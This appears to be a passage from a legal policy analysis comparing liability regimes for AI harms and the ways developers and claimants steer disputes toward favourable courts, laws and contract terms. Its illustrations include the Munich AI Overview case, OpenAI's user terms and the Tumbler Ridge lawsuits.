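The case for leaving AI to general law is strongest for harms that AI doesn't make much more likely. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability—do we need a new regime?*, Soyer and Tettenborn (2023) would keep the existing rules for property damage and purely financial loss, since they think AI adds too little risk to justify new ones. They write about English law, but their argument also applies to the codes. Courts can adjust the existing rules case by case, and firms can agree on different terms by contract. A general fault rule also covers harms that legislators didn't foresee.

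They don't defend it for everything. Like the scholars who would treat robots as employees, they object that a mistake can create liability when a human makes it but not when a computer does. They would therefore impose strict liability for death and personal injury, and create a special fault-based regime for injuries to dignity and reputation. They also warn, closely in line with the economics, that liability should not push firms into wholly disproportionate spending on precautions or make experiments so risky that developers of new technology become uninsurable.

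Bertolini's proposal bases liability on the system's risk instead of the kind of harm. For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, the single operator who controls the system and benefits economically from it would be strictly liable, so the victim would know whom to sue. The operator would buy insurance, build the cost into its prices and recover from other firms in the chain if they were responsible. Since nobody would have to prove fault, most of the disclosure rules and presumptions in the withdrawn directive would become unnecessary. Bertolini ranks a fault-based rule written specifically for high-risk AI as the next best option. He considers the directive as originally proposed worse than no directive, because it would have added a layer of European law while leaving the national differences in place.

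Bertolini argues mainly from compensation and legal certainty, but the safeguard example adds a safety argument. If simpler claims succeeded 80% of the time instead of 40%, the strictly liable developer would save €80 by spending €60 on the safeguard. The proposal's weak point is the choice of operator. If the shop is the operator, the developer is rewarded only through prices, insurance or a later claim. The study would also accept the AI Act's categories of provider and deployer, and making the provider liable would put the cost on the firm that can change the software.

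Soyer and Tettenborn object to classifying AI systems by abstract risk. They criticise the European Parliament's 2020 scheme, from which Bertolini takes the idea of the operator, as indeterminate, and think the liability rule should depend on which of the claimant's interests was injured. That is certainly easier for a judge, who can identify a broken hip without classifying the robot that caused it. A published list of high-risk systems is more useful to a firm deciding whether to insure, provided the list is short and clear. But the AI Act's list includes recruitment software, and a lost job opportunity is as hard for an insurer to price as a lost flat.

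The two proposals are similar for bodily injury, and economics supports them because the developer controls the precautions and the pedestrian can do little to prevent an accident. Only strict liability makes the developer take into account the accidents that happen despite its precautions. Neither proposal solves the problem of developers that can't pay damages. Strict liability without compulsory insurance could even favour thinly funded firms, which would sell the same robot more cheaply because they would never pay the full cost of an accident.

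## Can developers choose a favourable court or law?

The pedestrian hit by the delivery robot would probably collect €100,000 in France and might collect nothing in Japan. Anyone who may have to pay for such accidents would therefore prefer Japanese courts, or at least Japanese law. Whether a firm can arrange this depends on jurisdiction, governing law and enforcement. Jurisdiction determines which country's courts may hear the case. Governing law determines which country's rules the judge applies, and a German judge can apply French law to an accident in Lyon. If the loser doesn't pay, the victim needs to have the judgment enforced by the courts of a country where the loser has assets.

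### Which courts may hear the case

In the EU, the Brussels Ia Regulation sets the jurisdiction rules for defendants based in a member state. A victim can always sue in the defendant's home country, or can instead sue under Article 7(2) where the harmful event occurred or may occur. Since 1976 the EU's Court of Justice has read this as either the place where the defendant acted or the place where the damage happened, and the claimant chooses. If a developer in Dublin writes a bad update and its robot breaks a pedestrian's hip in Lyon, the pedestrian can sue in Ireland or in France.

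A false statement online can do damage wherever somebody reads it. The Court of Justice therefore lets victims claim for all the damage in the courts of the country where their interests are centred. This is usually where a person lives or where a company does most of its business.

Brussels Ia mostly leaves jurisdiction over claims against defendants from outside the EU to national law, which tends to be at least as generous to victims. German law also lets victims sue where the harm occurred. Article 14 of the French Civil Code goes further and lets a French citizen sue a foreign defendant in France even over an accident that happened abroad.

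According to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), a Japanese court can hear a claim against a foreign developer if the harm occurred in Japan, unless nobody could normally have foreseen harm there. It can also hear claims connected with the developer's business in Japan, and offering a service in Japanese is an important sign of such business. Most general chatbots answer in Japanese whether or not their developers have tried to enter the market, so a court may also look for more deliberate steps, such as a Japanese sign-up page or prices in yen.

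### Whose law the judge applies

Courts in every EU state except Denmark use the Rome II Regulation to decide which country's law governs most accidents. Under Article 4, the law of the country where the damage occurs applies, regardless of where the defendant acted or where the indirect consequences are felt. If the victim and the defendant both live in another country, that country's law applies instead. A judge can depart from both rules when the case is manifestly more closely connected with a different country.

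Article 14 of the Rome II Regulation lets the parties agree on a law after the harm has happened. They can agree beforehand only if all of them are acting commercially and have freely negotiated the choice, and even then they can't reduce the rights of third parties. A developer therefore can't use Article 14 to put a consumer's tort claim under Californian law through a chatbot's standard terms, and those terms have no effect on a pedestrian who never saw them.

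Rome II excludes violations of privacy and personality rights, including defamation, because the member states could not agree on a common rule. Each member state applies its own choice-of-law rule to these claims, as countries outside the EU do for all torts.

| Court | Injury, in a fault or keeper claim | False statement about somebody online |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Country where the damage occurs | Country where the defendant acted, or where the harm took effect if the victim asks for that |
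| Belgium | Country where the damage occurs | Either of these, as the victim chooses, unless the defendant could not have foreseen damage in the chosen country |
| Japan | Country where the result occurs | Country where the victim lives or has its main office |
| China | Country where the tort occurs | Country where the victim habitually lives |
| Quebec | Country of the harmful act, or of the injury if the defendant should have foreseen it there | The same rule |

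Product liability has its own rules on which country's law applies. Under Article 5 of Rome II, it is usually the law of the victim's own country if the developer marketed the product there. France still applies a 1973 Hague convention, which usually gives a similar result. Chinese law lets the victim choose the law of the producer's main place of business or of the place of damage instead of her own. In Quebec, she can choose between the law of the manufacturer's country and that of the place where the product was acquired.

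Most of these rules select the court or law of the place of harm, and where they allow a choice, they give it to the victim. Suppose a robot developer moves its headquarters from Paris to Dublin to avoid French liability rules. A pedestrian injured by one of its robots in Lyon can still sue in France, the French court will apply the same law as before, and Irish authorities must enforce the judgment. If the developer moves to Delaware or Shenzhen instead, the court and the law stay the same, but the judgment becomes harder to enforce.

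One Japanese rule does favour developers sued at home. According to METI, even when foreign law governs a tort, a Japanese court will allow the claim only if the facts would also be a tort under Japanese law, and will grant only remedies that Japanese law recognises. If a Japanese company ran its own delivery robots in Lyon and one of them hit somebody although nobody was careless, the victim would have a good claim in France under the keeper rule. A judge in Tokyo would start from French law but could dismiss the claim, because Japan has no such rule for movable things. The victim would do better to sue in Lyon and then ask a Japanese court to enforce the judgment.

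Purely financial loss is harder to locate than physical injury. The Court of Justice has held that the location of the claimant's bank account is not enough by itself to establish where the damage occurred, so a developer has more room to argue about the right court and law when its system has caused only financial loss.

### How the rules worked in Munich

In the Munich publishers' case over Google's AI Overview, LG München I took jurisdiction under Article 7(2) of Brussels Ia because the publishers have their seat in Munich and people there could open the overviews. That article would apply only if the defendant was an EU company, and Google serves European users through its Irish subsidiary. The court also held that neither data protection law, which covers only natural persons, nor the AI Act displaced national law.

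Rome II did not apply because the claim concerned a personality right, so the court determined the governing law under Article 40 of the Introductory Act to the German Civil Code. The default under Article 40 is the law of the country where the defendant acted, and Google could have argued that this was Ireland or the United States. But an injured party can demand the law of the country where the harm took effect instead, and the publishers had done so in their application. The overviews mainly addressed German-speaking users, so the harm took effect in Germany and German law applied.

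Google also asked the court to limit any order to Germany. The court refused, reasoning that Brussels Ia gave it jurisdiction over the cross-border dispute and that Article 36 requires other member states to recognise its decisions.

That reasoning is weak, because a duty to recognise an order doesn't settle how wide the order should be. A 2017 ruling of the Court of Justice supports the result better. An Estonian company had sued over comments on a Swedish website, and the court held that a demand to remove online content can't be split up by country, so a claimant must bring it before a court with jurisdiction over the whole damage. The Munich court had that jurisdiction. The objection that German law would then decide what Austrians may read has some force, but it matters little in practice when the statement concerns a German publisher.

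### Where a victim can enforce a judgment

Within the EU, a victim who wins in one member state can go straight to the enforcement authorities of another, which may refuse only on narrow grounds such as a conflict with public policy. The same applies to provisional orders like the Munich one if the court had jurisdiction over the main dispute and summoned the defendant to a hearing, as the Munich court did. In 2011 the Court of Justice held that the fines German courts impose for breaching an injunction are enforceable in other member states, although the money goes to the German treasury.

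Outside the EU, the victim usually needs a local court to accept the foreign judgment before it can be enforced. According to METI, Japan requires the judgment to be final, and neither its content nor the procedure may violate Japanese public policy. In 1997 Japan's Supreme Court refused on public policy grounds to enforce the punitive part of a Californian award, though the rest was enforceable.

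The United States is the most important country for enforcement because so many developers have their assets there. American states often enforce foreign damages awards for ordinary injuries. But the SPEECH Act, a 2010 federal statute, bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as strongly as the American constitution does or the defendant would also have lost in an American court. A German defamation order against an American chatbot developer would often fail this test, since German law doesn't always require the victim to prove that the statement was false.

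Foreign orders to change a service face similar resistance. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court ordered Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Google then obtained a ruling from a federal court in California that the order was unenforceable in the United States, but it remained binding in Canada. Such a ruling gives only partial protection to a developer with customers and revenue in the country that issued the order.

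### Court and arbitration clauses in user terms

The easiest way for a developer to choose a court is to name it in the terms that users accept. The terms that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published in early 2025 applied Chinese law to disputes and sent them to the courts where the company is registered, in Hangzhou. OpenAI's 2025 terms for American users required private arbitration instead of court proceedings and barred class actions. Its separate terms for Europe did not require arbitration.

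OpenAI probably used different terms in Europe because an arbitration clause would achieve little against consumers there. Under Brussels Ia, a consumer can sue in her own country's courts if the business directs its activities there, even from outside the EU. A clause agreed before the dispute can't remove this right. The Rome I Regulation on contracts preserves the mandatory protections of the consumer's own law. German law requires an arbitration agreement with a consumer to be in a separate document signed by the consumer, and French law doesn't let a business rely on an arbitration clause against somebody who was not acting in a professional capacity. Quebec's Consumer Protection Act prohibits clauses that force consumers into arbitration.

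Japan is a little more open to these clauses. Its courts must dismiss a case covered by a valid arbitration agreement if the defendant asks, although a transitional provision of the Arbitration Act lets consumers cancel such agreements. METI says consumer protection rules may also limit the effect of clauses choosing a foreign court or foreign law.

Business customers have much less protection, and many AI users count as businesses without realising it. The Court of Justice held in 2005 that somebody who buys something for both work and private use is a consumer under the jurisdiction rules only if the work use is negligible. A freelance translator who uses one chatbot subscription to translate contracts and find recipes may therefore have to sue in Hangzhou or San Francisco.

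Clauses also generally bind only the people who agreed to them, so the rejected flat applicant, the Munich publishers and the pedestrian can ignore them. Companies other than the developer may not be able to use them either. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users' claims into arbitration. That case concerned competition, but the same dispute could arise when an injured user sues both the company that built a model and the one that hosts it.

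### Delaying or withholding a launch

A developer can avoid a country's liability rules by not releasing its products there. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models (which process images as well as text) in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 did not allow people living in the EU, or companies with their main place of business there, to use the multimodal versions.

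The same licences allowed Europeans to use finished products that contained these models. If an American firm built one into a robot and sold the robot in France, a French victim could sue the robot's maker or importer. Withholding the model protects Meta from some direct claims by European business users but does little to protect the firms that build on it.

Not launching a product in a country can also change the governing law. Under Article 5 of Rome II, the law of the developer's own country applies if the developer could not reasonably have foreseen that its product, or one of the same type, would be marketed in the relevant country. This might help the developer of a robot that a tourist buys in Texas and takes home to Lyon, but would rarely help if the product is software that anyone can download.

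A chatbot available only in the United States can still falsely claim that a French doctor has a criminal conviction, and a French judge might agree to hear her case under Article 14 of the Civil Code. But fewer of her patients would see the accusation than if the chatbot were available in France, so she would suffer less harm.

Nothing in Meta's public statements suggested that its decision was a reaction to liability rules. Google delayed its Bard chatbot in the EU in 2023 because of questions from the Irish data protection authority. Companies have generally cited data protection, competition rules and the AI Act as their reasons for such decisions. Public explanations are weak evidence of private motives, but a firm that wanted softer liability rules would have had good reason to complain about the existing ones.

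### Keeping assets out of reach

European authorities have struggled to collect fines from Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition built on photographs from the internet. The French, Italian and Greek data protection authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The Dutch authority also said then that it was looking into whether the company's directors could be personally liable. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the Dutch fine unenforceable.

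Courts are especially reluctant to enforce another country's public fines. Someone who wins a civil judgment in Europe for lost earnings would have better prospects in an American court, but she would need a second lawsuit there to collect, which makes small claims pointless.

This strategy works only for a firm that earns little where it causes harm. A creditor can usually seize money that local customers owe the developer, so a company with thousands of French subscribers has assets in France whatever its corporate structure. But a developer can sell through a local subsidiary that has little money. Victims would then want to sue the parent, which is easier under product liability, if the parent is the manufacturer, than under a contract that names only the subsidiary.

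Authorities can also put pressure on intermediaries they can reach. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content, after the company failed to stop sending users' data to China. Similarly, a victim who can't reach the developer may be able to sue the importer or the shop that used the product.

### Suing first

A firm that expects a lawsuit can sometimes sue first and ask a court to declare that it is not liable. In March 2025 Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine with AI answers, did this in California after the media company News Corp accused it of copyright infringement. Brave later withdrew the suit, and *master list of lawsuits v ai* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024), a running record of American cases, lists it as a voluntary dismissal.

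Brussels Ia makes it more useful for a developer in Europe to sue first for a declaration that it is not liable. If the same dispute is before courts in two member states, the later court must normally wait until the earlier one has decided whether it has jurisdiction. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that a claim for such a declaration can rely on the same place-of-harm rule as a victim's claim. A developer in Dublin that receives a letter from a French pedestrian's lawyer could therefore sue the pedestrian in Ireland, where it wrote the software update at issue.

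The Irish judge would still look to the law of the place of harm, so the developer would gain delay, a familiar court, and an opponent who has to find lawyers abroad. That could be enough to make a pedestrian with a broken hip accept a low settlement. But she can prevent this by filing in France first, and she can ask French courts for provisional measures, including an expert inquiry, even while an Irish case is pending. American federal courts often refuse to hear such pre-emptive suits from people who expect a negligence claim, because the suits take the choice of when and where to sue away from the victim.

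Developers have had mixed results in steering American copyright cases to the courts they prefer. In February 2024, authors suing OpenAI in California accused it of "forum shopping for the most favorable schedule" because it was also litigating a similar case in New York (Law360, *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*). A year later, OpenAI asked a federal panel to bring twelve such cases together in Northern California (Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, *In re* order). The panel chose New York instead (Law360, *Millette v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*).

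### Passing the loss to business users

The most effective of these methods shifts the cost to someone else afterwards without changing the victim's rights. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 required customers to cover its losses from third parties' claims about the customers' own applications. They also capped OpenAI's liability to each customer at roughly what that customer had paid in the previous twelve months. In return, OpenAI promised to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims.

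Suppose a firm builds its delivery robot on a model supplied under similar terms. A pedestrian it injures can still sue the robot's maker, and also the model's developer if the model was a defective component. If she collects €100,000 from the developer, the developer can demand it back from the robot's maker. If she collects it from the robot's maker, which has paid the developer €5,000 that year, the maker can recover at most €5,000 from the developer. If the terms are valid and the robot's maker can pay, the developer bears almost none of the cost in either case, even though it is the firm that can retrain the model.

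A developer can benefit from choosing the law that governs its contracts with business customers. German courts review standard terms even between businesses, and they often strike down a clause that excludes liability for carelessly breaking a contract's essential duties. If the developer is abroad and the contract names Californian or Irish law, a German customer generally loses this protection. Germany's mandatory rules would still apply only if the contract had no foreign connection apart from the choice-of-law clause. Unlike large customers, a small company that accepts the terms online can't negotiate better ones.

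### Claimants choose courts too

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier banned the killer's ChatGPT account over worrying conversations, but the killer had opened a second one. Victims and their families sued OpenAI in California, arguing that it was negligent because it did not tell the police (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026)). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that there are now at least 37 claims. The province's government also sued in California on 21 September (Jamaica Observer's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026)).

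OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits heard in British Columbia. It argues that they raise questions about the province's police, schools, mental health care and gun laws, and that the province's interest in these questions far outweighs California's interest in regulating companies based there. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that the company also says a Californian court has no power to summon many of the witnesses.

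That is a fair point about what the police and doctors knew, but the claims are mainly about what OpenAI knew and decided, and the company holds that evidence. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the killer's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In early December, a federal judge in California ordered the company to make those conversations public in the lawsuits (Owen, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

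American courts have other advantages for claimants, who can demand a wide range of documents before trial, have a jury set damages, and often hire a lawyer who works for a share of the award. In 1978, Canada's Supreme Court capped compensation for pain and suffering at 100,000 Canadian dollars, a limit that has since risen several-fold with inflation. A California judge might still apply British Columbia's law to some questions, including damages.

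Claimants who sue in the United States also face American defences, including constitutional ones that a Canadian court would not apply. OpenAI argues that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

American judges can dismiss a case that a foreign court could handle much more conveniently, and since 1981 the US Supreme Court has told them to give less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of an American court. Judges often require the defendant to accept the foreign court's jurisdiction as a condition of dismissal, so a dismissal would normally move the claims to Canada rather than end them. British Columbia is a common-law province with no civil code, but a victim in Quebec, Germany or Japan would have much the same reasons to sue in California.

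When news publishers sued OpenAI in Ontario for using their articles to train ChatGPT, it took the opposite position and argued that the case belonged in an American court. The Canadian Press, one of the publishers in the case, reported in *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026) that the Ontario Court of Appeal disagreed in November 2026. The two positions are legally compatible because the facts differ. They also show that a developer's preferred court depends on the claim, so no single headquarters location would always suit it.

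Claimants also choose between courts within a country. Campact, the German association that won an order against xAI, is based in Verden but sued in Hamburg. German law lets the victim of an online statement sue more or less wherever it had an effect, and Hamburg's press judges have a reputation for being receptive to such claims.

### Who gains from the differences?

Nannini (2025), in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, argues that differences between national liability rules hurt European AI companies and help large foreign ones. A start-up in Tallinn must learn new rules for each EU country it enters, while an American or Chinese company that has already grown large at home can afford lawyers in all of them. Nannini also thinks foreign firms can choose where to enter the EU based on liability rules, while a European firm is bound by its home country's rules from the start.

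Legal costs weigh more heavily on small companies. Suppose legal advice costs €10,000 per member state, an invented figure. Covering all 27 costs €270,000, which is 13.5% of revenue for a start-up that earns €2 million and about 0.01% for a company that earns €2 billion. Losing a lawsuit also burdens a small company more, because a large one can spread the cost of a judgment over many customers.

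The argument about entry points is much weaker because the place of harm determines the law. An American developer that enters the EU through Ireland owes a pedestrian injured in France the same compensation as one that enters through France. A favourable entry point helps only while the developer operates nowhere else, and a start-up can get the same benefit by launching abroad before it launches at home.

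Much of Nannini's evidence doesn't directly concern differences between national liability laws. One study cited in the paper found that the EU's data protection regulation cut companies' profits by 8.1% on average, and by 8.5% for small ones. But that regulation is largely uniform across the EU, so the study is weak evidence of what 27 different laws cost companies. According to figures the paper cites, small and medium-sized firms spend 2.5% of turnover on compliance and large ones 1.8%. This supports the claim that compliance weighs more on smaller firms, but the figures don't separate out liability costs. Nannini gives clearer evidence that claimants respond to differences between courts, since patent owners in Germany choose among three main courts according to speed and success rates.

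Developers may gain from differences between national laws even without choosing a court or law. If a victim must hire a lawyer in another country, or can't find out which law applies, she is less likely to sue. Firms that face many small claims save the most. But uncertainty about which law applies also makes insurance harder to price and worries customers, which hurts careful developers too.

Nannini's paper is a policy analysis and doesn't measure how AI firms respond to differences in liability law. The launch decisions, lawsuits and contracts described above show what developers can do, but not how often liability law is the reason. The EU's new product liability rules may soon allow a better test, because Germany keeps the development-risk defence for most products and Finland's bill leaves it out. Researchers could begin to separate the effect of liability law from that of language,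 market size and regulation if developers of similar size released the same robots or software later in Finland than in Germany, or paid more in Finland for the same insurance cover.
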